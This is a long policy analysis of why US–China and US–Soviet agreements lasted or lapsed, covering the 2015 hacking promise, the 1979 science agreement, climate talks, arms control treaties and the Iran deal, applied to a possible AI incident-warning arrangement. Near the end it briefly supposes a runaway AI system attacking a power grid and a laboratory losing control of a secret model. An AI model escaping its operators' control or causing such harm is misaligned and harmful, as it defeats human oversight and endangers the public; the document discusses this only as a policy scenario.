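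At the third session, a month after Donald Trump won the presidency, officials recommended meeting once a year instead of twice. In April 2017 Trump and Xi replaced the existing high-level talks with four new dialogues, one of them on law enforcement and cybersecurity. At that dialogue's meeting on 4 October 2017, both sides confirmed the 2015 promise and said all the earlier documents remained valid. The two presidents repeated the commitments in Beijing that November.

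The two governments never held the cyber dialogue again. *The Rise and Fall of China-US Dialogues* (Tiezzi, 2023) explains how all four of their dialogues lapsed. The Trump administration gave up on the economic dialogue because it thought China was not serious about reform. China cancelled the diplomatic and security dialogue in 2018, after Washington imposed sanctions on part of the Chinese military and approved an arms sale to Taiwan. The other two, including the cyber dialogue, stopped without an announcement from either government. Neither government had formally withdrawn from the 2015 agreement.

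### Counting the intrusions

The best public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, which investigated break-ins for its customers and monitored many of their networks. In June 2016 it published a study of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in support of Chinese state interests. It counted 262 "compromises", or successful entries into a victim's network from outside, by these groups between early 2013 and May 2016. Of these, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries.

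FireEye counted more than 70 compromises in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The decline began in mid-2014. Compromises fell further shortly before Xi's visit in September 2015, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. Sanger's *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's explanation of the decline.

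Some hacking continued. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One of them spent months inside an American technology company and packed files on navigation software into archives, probably to copy them out. Others entered the networks of semiconductor firms, where FireEye saw no theft. None of these cases clearly broke the agreement, because FireEye could not tell who would have used the data.

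The figures have other weaknesses. FireEye could count only the intrusions that it or its customers noticed, so careful hackers are less likely to appear in the data. A count of intrusions also doesn't measure how much each hacker took or how valuable it was. Some groups may have turned to other targets. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters (2016) that since late 2015 he had seen a flurry of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. A shift to other countries can't fully explain the decline in the United States, though, because FireEye also recorded a decline elsewhere.

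Even US officials disagreed at first. In November 2015, counterintelligence chief Bill Evanina said he had seen "no indication" of a change, while anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese military had cut back its commercial theft.

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still breaking into American companies' networks to steal from them. In December the Justice Department indicted two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who it said had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Their group allegedly attacked firms that run computer systems for other companies and used that access to reach clients' data in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this violated China's 2015 promise. Beijing called the charges fabricated.

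China probably resumed commercial hacking, or never entirely stopped. The indictment was detailed, and several allied governments publicly supported it. But neither of the accused men has stood trial, and the Trump administration had its own reasons to make these accusations, since it used the Trade Representative's findings to justify tariffs.

### Why the intrusions fell

The agreement cannot have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier. It may have helped keep the numbers low for some months afterwards, but FireEye's data end in May 2016, too soon to tell whether it did.

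American pressure fits the dates better. Prosecutors announced the indictments in May 2014, and the decline began within weeks. FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken the indictments more seriously than many Americans did. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, but it could explain the second drop before Xi's visit. It was almost certainly the reason for Meng's trip. FireEye also gives some credit to public exposure of Chinese hacking. That may be right, but the best-known exposure was Mandiant's 2013 report, so FireEye was partly judging the effect of its own work.

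Xi's reforms of the military are an equally plausible cause of the fall in intrusions. From 2013 he punished officials who used state resources for private purposes, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new Party group on internet security. Military hackers who sold secrets to local companies on the side would have had good reason to stop. At the end of 2015 Xi moved the military's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force. This came too late to cause the first drop, but preparations for it may have disrupted the units' work. If the reforms were the main cause, the fall was partly a by-product of Xi's effort to control the military, and hacking could return once the new organisation was ready.

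The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods in 2016, although one group replaced some of its tools after a report exposed them. The December 2018 indictment supports this explanation more strongly. It dates the attacks on service firms to about 2014, the year FireEye's count began to fall. A hacker who enters one such firm can reach dozens of its clients without breaking into each one separately.

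Pressure and the military reforms probably both contributed to the early decline in hacking, and better concealment probably explains part of what followed. The evidence does not show exactly how much each factor mattered, and it gives little support to the idea that the promise itself changed much.

### Judging a violation

Even if the dialogue had continued, the United States could not easily have used it to prove a violation. If the FBI had traced a theft to an office of the Ministry of State Security, it would have had to explain how it knew in order to convince Guo, perhaps by revealing that it was reading the hackers' messages. Officials from that ministry attended the dialogue and could have warned their colleagues. American negotiators faced the same difficulty when they accused Russia of testing a banned missile but did not want to expose their sources.

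The case of the stolen personnel files suggests how such a discussion might have gone. China arrested a handful of hackers shortly before Xi's visit and said they were connected to the theft. After the first dialogue, Xinhua reported that an investigation had found the theft to be an ordinary crime, not a state attack. American officials did not say whether they agreed. Neither government had a way to test the other's account, and the dialogue had no specialists with a mandate to examine the evidence together.

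More time might have helped somewhat. In three meetings within a year, officials agreed on forms and telephone procedures. A few more years of exchanging malware samples might have given the network experts some confidence in each other's technical judgement. They might then have agreed, for example, on what evidence one side had to provide before the other had to investigate. But the experts would still have depended on a Chinese police ministry to investigate a Chinese intelligence service.

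The promise did give Washington a standard to appeal to. Before 2015, American officials could only say commercial hacking was wrong, and Beijing could answer that every country spies. In 2018, Rosenstein could quote words Xi had accepted. This made the accusation more embarrassing for Beijing and probably made it easier for allies to join the accusation. But by then the two governments had gone over a year without holding the dialogue in which they might have discussed it.

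## US–China agreements on science and climate

Obama and Xi issued a joint statement on climate change on 25 September 2015, the day they made their promise about hacking. Their governments' climate talks had already produced targets for both countries and would soon help bring the Paris Agreement into force. The talks have broken down three times since, in 2017, 2022 and 2025. A 1979 agreement on science and technology, which is much less ambitious, is still in force.

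### The umbrella agreement of 1979

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement (STA) in Washington on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024) shows that officials wrote it quickly. Beijing sent a draft on 1 January, based on agreements it had just signed with France and West Germany, and the Americans replied two days later with a longer version. The United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and hoped to sell technology to the Chinese. Deng wanted foreign science to help modernise an economy damaged by years of political upheaval.

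The *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, reprinted by the USC U.S.-China Institute, commits neither government to any particular research. Agencies write their own accords under it, which settle the subject, who pays and who owns any inventions. A joint commission plans and monitors the work and should normally meet once a year. Each side has one office responsible between meetings, today the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The agreement lasts five years at a time, and the agencies' accords do not automatically end when it does.

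The STA is not a treaty, so it never needed Senate approval. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) estimates that it covers about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 smaller agreements, on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion. Few of them would interest a president, but some mattered a great deal. One long study under the STA helped to prevent millions of birth defects, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an article from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

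### How it survived

After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, American scientists had to put joint projects on hold while the two governments decided what to do, as Spector reported in *U.S. China Research Gets Caught In Cross Fire Of Student Uprising*. Two years later the governments added an annex on intellectual property to the STA, which suggests they meant to keep the programme. DeMarco describes most of the STA's renewals as a formality, and the renewals continued after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the EP-3 collision.

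The STA's dullness probably protected it, since a government that wanted to show anger got more attention by cancelling a minister's visit than by stopping a study of crop pests. The agencies also had their own partners and could change the content of the work without reopening the main text. But the STA was easy to keep because it required little. An agency that lost interest could let a project expire without violating the agreement, so four decades of renewals don't prove that the cooperation went well.

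Renewing the STA became harder in 2016, when intellectual property was again in dispute. The lawyer Mark Cohen describes one of the problems in China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025). The STA promised a fair division of rights in joint inventions, but in his reading, a State Council regulation gave technology developed in China to the Chinese side. The science ministry, which had negotiated the STA, could not overrule the State Council. Beijing changed the regulation in 2019, after Washington brought a case at the World Trade Organization.

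The STA expired without much notice during these talks. The State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) records that it ended on 26 October 2017 and that officials signed a six-month extension at the end of January 2018, backdated to October. They also had to extend some accords whose terms ended with the STA's. Later in 2018, the first Trump administration renewed the STA for five years.

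### The fight over renewal

The STA was next due to expire on 27 August 2023, about six months after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. Before the expiry date, Republican members of Congress asked the State Department to let the agreement lapse. They pointed out that the two countries' weather agencies had planned research balloons together under the STA in 2018, and that China had later used similar technology to spy on American military sites. They predicted that China would "continue to look for opportunities to exploit partnerships" for military ends, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

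Hong Kong Free Press' *US seeks to extend China science accord but only briefly for now* (2023) reported that Washington asked to extend the science and technology agreement (STA) by only six months. The two governments agreed to that extension and then to a second of the same length, and the STA lapsed again on 27 August 2024. In October, John Moolenaar, who chaired the House select committee on China, said that scientific collaboration directly helped China to modernise its armed forces. His committee had found that federal research money supported work that advanced Chinese hypersonic and nuclear weapons, AI and semiconductors, according to The Washington Times (2024).

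Other critics thought China was an unreliable partner. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that China withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and says that in 2019 China cut off access to coronavirus research in Wuhan that the United States was helping to fund. In 2017, American patent officials found more than 400 Chinese patents that came from STA projects but had earned American firms nothing.

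More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter in favour of renewing the US–China Science and Technology Agreement (STA), according to the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *A Victim of Geopolitical Tensions*. DeMarco argues that export controls, not the STA, determine which technology may go to China, and that members of Congress raised most of the same fears in hearings in 1979. Chinese scientists now contribute to almost 30 percent of the world's research papers, nearly twice the American share (Simon and Wagner, *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, 2025), so a country that stops working with them will know less about what they are doing.

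The select committee's evidence is mostly about universities, which did not need the STA to work with Chinese colleagues. Ending the agreement would therefore not have stopped the projects that worried the committee most. But the case for renewal is also weaker, because the STA seems to have had little influence on how much scientists worked together. According to Simon and Wagner, papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, although the STA was in force for nearly all of that time. The decline began around the time the Justice Department launched its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that made many scientists wary of Chinese partners.

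Nobody has published a good account of what China's military gained from STA projects. Congress required a report on this every two years until it repealed the requirement in 2016.

### The narrower text of December 2024

The two governments signed a new version of their science and technology cooperation agreement in Beijing on 13 December 2024, five weeks before Biden left office. It runs for five years from August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

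| | Before | Since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Government agencies, with encouragement for universities and others | Government agencies only |
| Subjects | Any field both sides agreed on | Basic research, excluding the development of AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and similar technologies |
| Researchers | Best efforts to help them enter, leave and reach sites and data | The same, plus a clause against arbitrary detention and exit bans |
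| Data | Results normally open to other scientists | An added annex on transparency and reciprocity |

Simon and Wagner also list a binding way to settle disputes as an addition. Some of the other changes are weaker than they look. CSIS treats the promise of access to places and data as an answer to recent American worries, but the same words are in the 1979 text. The clause against arbitrarily detaining researchers is new, but it uses "should" instead of the "shall" of a firm obligation.

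The exclusion of universities from the STA may matter more in China than in the United States. CSIS explains that Washington had always thought the agreement governed only its own agencies' work, while Beijing took it as approval for all scientific contact. A Chinese dean who wants to invite an American colleague can no longer rely as much on the agreement if a Party official objects.

The September 2026 dialogue does not clearly fit under the STA, because McKenzie (2024) reports that the agreement excludes work related to developing technologies such as AI. Officials might argue that comparing safety tests is not development, but few would want to defend that argument before Moolenaar's committee.

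The STA is in force in 2026, but it is hard to find much official work under it. In 2025 CSIS described cooperation between the governments as "highly constrained", partly because the National Institutes of Health had barred its grant recipients from sharing money with foreign partners. Cohen noted press reports that the State Department would close the office that handles science agreements. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, still lists public health, environmental science and disaster prevention as fields of cooperation, but most of the recent events it describes are student exchanges, seminars and Track 2 talks. In July the Pentagon published a list of 130 research institutions that it accuses of problematic activities. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) says 88 are Chinese, including Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong,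 two of the country's leading universities.

### From the working group to Paris, 2013 to 2016

In April 2013 Secretary of State John Kerry visited Beijing and agreed to set up a Climate Change Working Group. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, led it. By July the group had chosen five subjects: heavy vehicles, electricity grids, carbon capture, emissions data, and energy use in buildings and industry.

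After about nine months of private negotiation, Obama and Xi jointly announced national climate targets in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States aimed to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China aimed for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and for about a fifth of its energy to come from non-fossil sources by then.

Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that the deal required China to do nothing for 16 years. This was unfair, because the White House estimated that China would have to build 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of zero-emission power plants to meet the energy target, close to the capacity of all American power stations. But Xi had promised mainly what his government already wanted. Coal smoke was polluting Chinese cities, and Chinese firms made solar panels and wind turbines. Putnam found that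 governments at the 1978 Bonn summit had also promised mainly what they had reasons at home to do.

The negotiators also worked around an old dispute between rich and poor countries. The UN climate convention of 1992 gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", which China took to mean that only rich countries had to limit their emissions. The 2014 announcement added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances", so that a country's duties could grow as it became richer. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 uses the same phrase.

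Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou on 3 September 2016. To take effect, the agreement needed 55 countries that produced 55 percent of the world's emissions, and the United States and China produced about 38 percent. It took effect on 4 November, four days before Trump won the presidency. Obama had joined without asking the Senate, so Trump did not need its approval to withdraw. He announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, and the working group did not meet during his first term.

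### Kerry, Xie and the contacts below them

Some American states and laboratories kept working with China without the federal government. Governor Jerry Brown of California met Xi in Beijing within a week of Trump's announcement and signed an agreement on clean technology with China's science ministry. Californian officials had been advising China on carbon trading for several years, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had worked with Chinese colleagues on energy efficiency since 1988. Xie moved to Tsinghua University, where he led a climate institute that partnered with one Brown founded at Berkeley in 2019. These contacts preserved access to people and data, but a governor could not commit the United States to a national emissions target.

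Biden made Kerry his climate envoy in 2021, and Beijing brought Xie back as Kerry's counterpart. The two men had known each other for many years and worked quickly. At the UN conference in Glasgow that November, they surprised other delegations with a joint declaration. China promised a national plan to control methane, and the two sides agreed to set up a working group.

In September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Kerry that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship turned to desert. Beijing suspended the climate talks in August 2022 after Pelosi visited Taiwan, before the new working group had done much. Kerry and Xie stayed in touch informally but could not restart official talks until Biden and Xi agreed to resume them in Bali that November.

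Kerry and Xie's friendship did not guarantee agreement either. Kerry spent several days in Beijing in July 2023 and left without a joint statement. He and Xie reached an agreement that November at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and the governments published it just before the Woodside summit. Both governments promised to start the working group and to support tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also promised that their next national targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, whereas China's earlier targets had dealt mainly with carbon dioxide.

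Trust between two experienced envoys probably helped most with this kind of drafting. Each knew roughly what the other could get approved at home and could try out a phrase in private before anyone had to defend it. But the work did not depend entirely on them. Both retired within a few months of Sunnylands, and the working group still met under their successors, John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin, in Washington in May 2024 and in Beijing that September.

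Trump ended this phase too. On his first day back in office he ordered a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. There is no sign that the working group has met since he returned. The May summit results listed in *Trump, Xi reached trade, security agreements during their summit in China* (Tekin, 2026) concern Iran, North Korea, aircraft, farm goods and rare earths. In September the White House announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

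### What each kind of agreement could do

Trump's first term allows a fairly direct comparison between the climate programme and the STA. In 2017 he announced that he would leave the Paris Agreement, but a year later his administration renewed the STA with China. The STA contained no target for him to reject, and no earlier president had made it famous. Obama's personal involvement had helped the climate programme get through the US and Chinese bureaucracies, but it also gave Trump a reason to drop it.

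Some climate work survived that period because it ran under the STA. The US–China Clean Energy Research Center, founded in 2009, was a ten-year programme of the American Energy Department and the Chinese science ministry, with more than 1,000 participants. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials on both sides praised it, but some American companies complained that it had helped Chinese electric car makers compete with them.

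However, a commission of science officials could not have produced the 2014 targets, because only the presidents could commit their countries to changes in power stations, cars and factories. The climate programme had no standing commission or renewal date, so after each break the two governments had to make a new political decision before their experts could meet officially.

The targets have depended less on the meetings. In September 2025, with no American partner left, Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10 percent below their peak by 2035. The target covers all greenhouse gases and the whole economy, as Xie had agreed with Kerry at Sunnylands. The Biden administration had set the same kind of target before leaving office, but Trump abandoned it.

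## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Rivals have usually kept their least demanding agreements longest. The table compares the 2015 Iran nuclear deal with eleven of the agreements and programmes described so far. The Iran deal is a useful test because it had strong experts and inspectors, but the American and Iranian presidents did not meet.

| Agreement | Who committed | Before and after | Experts' meetings | How the sides checked | What became of it |
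|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Leaders, with Senate approval | Part of SALT I; protocol in 1974 | Commission, at least twice a year | Satellites | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II (1979) | Leaders; no Senate vote | Followed the 1974 outline | The same commission | Satellites | Both sides kept most limits until 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Leaders, with Senate approval | Followed Reykjavik | Commission on request; none from 2003 to 2016 | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | US withdrew in 2019 |
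| START I and New START (1991, 2010) | Leaders, with Senate approval | Fourteen months without inspections between them | Commissions and inspection teams | Inspections and data exchange | Expired in 2009 and 2026 |
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | Heads of the two navies | Protocol in 1973 | Yearly review | Each navy's own reports | In force; recent reviews uncertain |
| Threshold Test Ban (1974) | Leaders; Senate approval in 1990 | Joint experiment in 1988 | Weapons scientists, for the experiment | Instruments on site and seismometers | In force, but testing soon stopped |
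| US–China laboratory exchange (1995) | Laboratories, with official approval | Nuclear security centre in 2016 | Visits and workshops | Nothing to check | Ended in 1999 |
| US–China maritime talks (1998) | Defence ministries | Rules of behaviour in 2014 | Regular meetings, with breaks | Each side's own reports | In use |
| Hacking promise (2015) | Presidents, without a treaty | Repeated in 2017 | Four sessions in two years | No agreed method | Talks lapsed; US alleged violations |
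| Science agreement (1979) | Leaders, by executive agreement | Repeated renewals | Joint commission and agencies | Little to check | In force, but narrower |
| Climate statements (2014–2023) | Presidents and envoys | Several, with long breaks | Working group, irregularly | Each country's own reports | Talks stopped in 2025 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Ministers of seven countries and the EU | Interim deal in 2013 | Joint Commission, at least every three months | International inspectors | US withdrew in 2018 |

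Neither a leader's backing nor a commission distinguishes the agreements that lasted from those that didn't. Leaders signed the ABM Treaty, which lasted thirty years, but they also made the hacking promise, whose dialogue lasted two years. New START had an active commission for a decade and still collapsed.

### Summits

A summit gives officials a deadline, as Nixon's visit to Moscow did for SALT I and Xi's visit to Washington did for the hacking promise. Leaders have also broken deadlocks that their officials had no authority to break, as Gorbachev did at Reykjavik. Leaders' approval also protects the experts, and without it American and Soviet weapons scientists could not have measured each other's explosions.

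Summits that made a government keep its promises are much harder to find, and the pressure on Xi in 2015 ended with his visit. Leaders also could not bind their successors. Carter built on Ford's outline for SALT II, but George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, and Trump withdrew it from the Paris Agreement.

*Summit Meetings* (Druckman and Wallensteen, 2021) covers just over a hundred meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. It compares the number of meetings each year with the number of wars either country was fighting. Leaders met more often in years with more wars, and after the Cold War the correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that conflicts gave leaders a reason to meet but that the meetings did not help to manage the conflicts.

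This test is crude. It counts a ten-minute talk between Obama and Putin the same as three days in Tehran in 1943, and many of the later meetings took place on the sidelines of gatherings such as the G20. A count of wars also can't show whether an arms agreement lasted. But the figures make it hard to believe that frequent meetings are enough. American and Russian presidents met eight times in 2010, the year they signed New START, and Russia seized Crimea four years later.

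### Trust between leaders

Negotiators tend to give personal relations more credit than scholars do. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler sides with the negotiators. He argues that two leaders who meet face to face can form a bond that changes how each sees the other's intentions, so that they stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Reagan and Gorbachev are his main example. Holmes and Wheeler, in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, describe the two leaders' four summits between 1985 and 1988 as a chain in which each meeting continued the work of earlier ones.

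The reviewers of Wheeler's book accept that such bonds exist but doubt how much they explain. Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-4*, point out that only one of Wheeler's three cases produced both trust and an agreement. In another, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other at Lahore, and Pakistan's generals then sabotaged the result. Janice Stein adds two cases. Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, yet their countries' peace agreement has lasted for decades. Trump and Kim Jong-un of North Korea expressed great confidence in each other, but their second summit still failed.

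Leaders can also misjudge each other. University of Birmingham's *Trump and Putin should not meet face-to-face (at least not like this)* warns that one leader may fake a rapport to exploit the other's trust, although it says people judge sincerity better in person than on a screen. fp21's *Does UNGA Matter?*, a review of this research, concludes that nobody can yet say exactly how such meetings affect foreign policy. Trust between Trump and Xi might help them read each other's signals, but it would have less effect on the officials who wrote the November chip rule or the Chinese security agencies that have to decide whether to report an incident.

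### Series of agreements

In a series of negotiations, the two sides can postpone a hard question without losing what they have already settled. The experts at Reykjavik left cruise missiles at sea unsettled, but START I still used the totals they had agreed on. But a series doesn't continue automatically. New START followed a long line of treaties and expired without a successor because Washington and Moscow no longer wanted the same kind of treaty.

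*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) explains fixed terms as insurance. Governments sign an agreement without knowing how it will work out, and a fixed term lets them leave or renegotiate if the agreement becomes worth less than they expected. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for an end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) examines a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and finds end dates in more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. It is surprising that end dates are so common if one thinks that governments make promises credible by limiting their own freedom to back out.

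The earlier cases show that an end date can both help and endanger an agreement. Renewal talks let Washington and Beijing narrow their science agreement in 2024 instead of ending it. But a government that wants to leave an agreement with an end date can simply wait for it to expire. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* reports that some experts wanted a shorter extension of New START in 2021, conditional on Russia's good faith in new talks. Biden instead extended the treaty for the full five years without conditions, and Putin suspended Russia's participation after two. It is unclear whether a shorter extension would have worked better. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, but the United States left both on six months' notice.

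Renegotiation also works only if governments can tell what the agreement has achieved, which was hard even for the 1972 naval rules. If serious AI incidents are rare, two or three years without one will be weak evidence that a warning agreement is working. An early end date would therefore force governments to judge the agreement mostly on luck.

### Standing technical channels

Experts with a mandate were most effective at settling what a promise meant. The SALT commission's rules for dismantling launchers are the clearest example. Inspections also trained people who later helped negotiate New START. Military and scientific channels often survived crises, as the naval reviews did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

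These commissions could do little about a deliberate violation. The SALT commission could not make Moscow dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the INF commission could not make it give up the 9M729 missile. A channel also lasts only as long as both governments permit it. The New START commission and the US–China laboratory exchange both ended when they lost that permission.

### The Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Obama had spoken to Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, by phone in September 2013, but the two never met.

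Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, joined the talks in February 2015. Moniz was a nuclear physicist and Salehi a nuclear engineer. Washington wanted Iran to need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. That time depends on how many centrifuges Iran runs, how efficient they are and how much partly enriched uranium it already has. A negotiator who understands the calculation can therefore accept more centrifuges in return for a smaller uranium stockpile. Moniz and Salehi could work through these trade-offs and were senior enough for their answers to count. The final text allowed Iran about 5,000 working centrifuges and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

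Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a Joint Commission of all the parties handled disputes. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and sent the surplus abroad. International inspectors monitored the enrichment plants closely and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the monitoring covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases, where inspectors might have learned things that would help the United States choose targets in a war.

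Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He complained mainly that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or regional allies. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year.

The case shows little more than that good experts, a working commission and strong inspections did not stop a new president from leaving. It had neither a presidential meeting nor a treaty, so it can't show whether either one might have helped. American presidents also left the ABM and INF treaties, which did have presidential meetings behind them.

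The lack of a treaty may also have been a symptom of the real weakness, which was opposition in Congress. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the number required, so Obama had no hope of getting the two-thirds he would have needed for a treaty. *Ratification premium*, a study of how presidents win approval for arms treaties, argues that presidents with a dovish reputation have to concede more to win it, usually by spending more on weapons that the treaty does not cover. Obama could perhaps have won more support with such concessions, but probably not enough.

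Iran was also far weaker than the United States, which could leave the nuclear deal without fearing an equal response. Abandoning an AI agreement with China might harm the United States more, because Chinese laboratories could respond with powerful systems of their own.

### Easy promises

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes found that governments mostly keep their agreements, and that most breaches come from unclear texts, limited capacity or changed circumstances. In those cases, the remedy is consultation, technical help and more openness, which standing commissions offer.

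In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that governments usually comply with their agreements but doubt what this proves, since governments choose which agreements to sign and may avoid those they would be tempted to break. They imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts the wrong notes at its concerts and finds no more than at a rival school. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

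Downs and his co-authors measure the "depth" of an agreement by how much it changes what governments would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for a while. The threat of two rounds of this punishment is enough to protect a 5 percent cut. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, and even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but in general, deeper agreements need stronger penalties.

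By this standard, SALT was shallow. The Interim Agreement mostly froze launchers where they were, and SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The INF Treaty and START I were deeper, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as exceptions, because the Soviet Union was then changing so quickly that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty.

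The objection applies to many of the cases in the table. The science agreement and the naval rules are still in force, but they required little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute critical of arms control, goes further. It argues that Washington is so anxious to protect negotiations that it avoids acting on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped complying.

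A shallow agreement can still be worth having, as Downs and his co-authors say. Two navies that want to avoid collisions benefit from rules that neither has much reason to break. A duty to report AI incidents could be shallow or deep, depending on the notification threshold. Beijing and Washington would probably each want to warn the other about a runaway system attacking the other's power grid. Each would be much less willing to report that one of its laboratories had lost control of a secret model for an hour with no harm done, because this would expose a weakness to a rival.

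Linking AI talks to trade could close the incident channel during a tariff dispute. But trade is also one of the few means either government has of punishing the other for breaking a promise, and Downs and his co-authors list linkage among the ways governments can punish violations without a court.

### Monitoring and military secrets

A government that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat, but rivals seldom agree to inspection. Coe and Vaynman explain that an arms deal has to reveal enough about each side for the other to see that it is complying, but not so much that it helps the other win a war. Sometimes no arrangement meets both conditions.

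They work this out in a model of a state that promises not to build a weapon. Leaving out a discount for the future, the state will keep a deal without inspections only if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. Suppose p is 0.2, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The right side is then 5 and the left side is 2 + 8d, so the deal holds only if d is at least 0.375. If satellites and spies give a 20 percent chance of detection, the two states need inspections to make up the difference. But the inspectors may also see where the host keeps its air defences, so the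 host may prefer no deal.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on the arms talks between the two world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors had been able to tell civil from military aviation in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept inspections at home because the Admiralty feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

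The same trade-off delayed the INF Treaty. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, with a sensor at one missile plant.

AI looks more like aircraft than battleships, since the same chips and often the same model can serve a hospital or an army. Between the wars, the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have been easier to check but ruinous for their economies. A limit on every large AI system would also be easier to check but would do similar economic harm. Exchanging warnings and test methods mostly avoids the problem because neither requires access to the other side's secrets. For stricter agreements, Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the problem: a third party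 that both sides trust, better sensors, and more open societies. China is not an open society, and it is hard to think of a third party that both governments would trust inside their data centres.

### Other explanations

The sample is biased because nearly all the cases are agreements that governments managed to conclude. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Most rivals, most of the time, had no agreement for a summit or a commission to sustain. The sample is also small, with only twelve cases, and the cases are not independent. SALT II used the ABM Treaty's commission, and some of the same people worked on several treaties.

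Good relations could explain both the summits and the durable agreements. If so, holding more summits would not in itself make agreements last. The 1970s offer some support for this explanation, because SALT was part of a wider easing of tension. But War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, points out that the two sides negotiated the INF Treaty while relations were tense. Fear can also bring rivals together. The Cuban missile crisis gave both leaders their first strong push towards arms control, according to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*.

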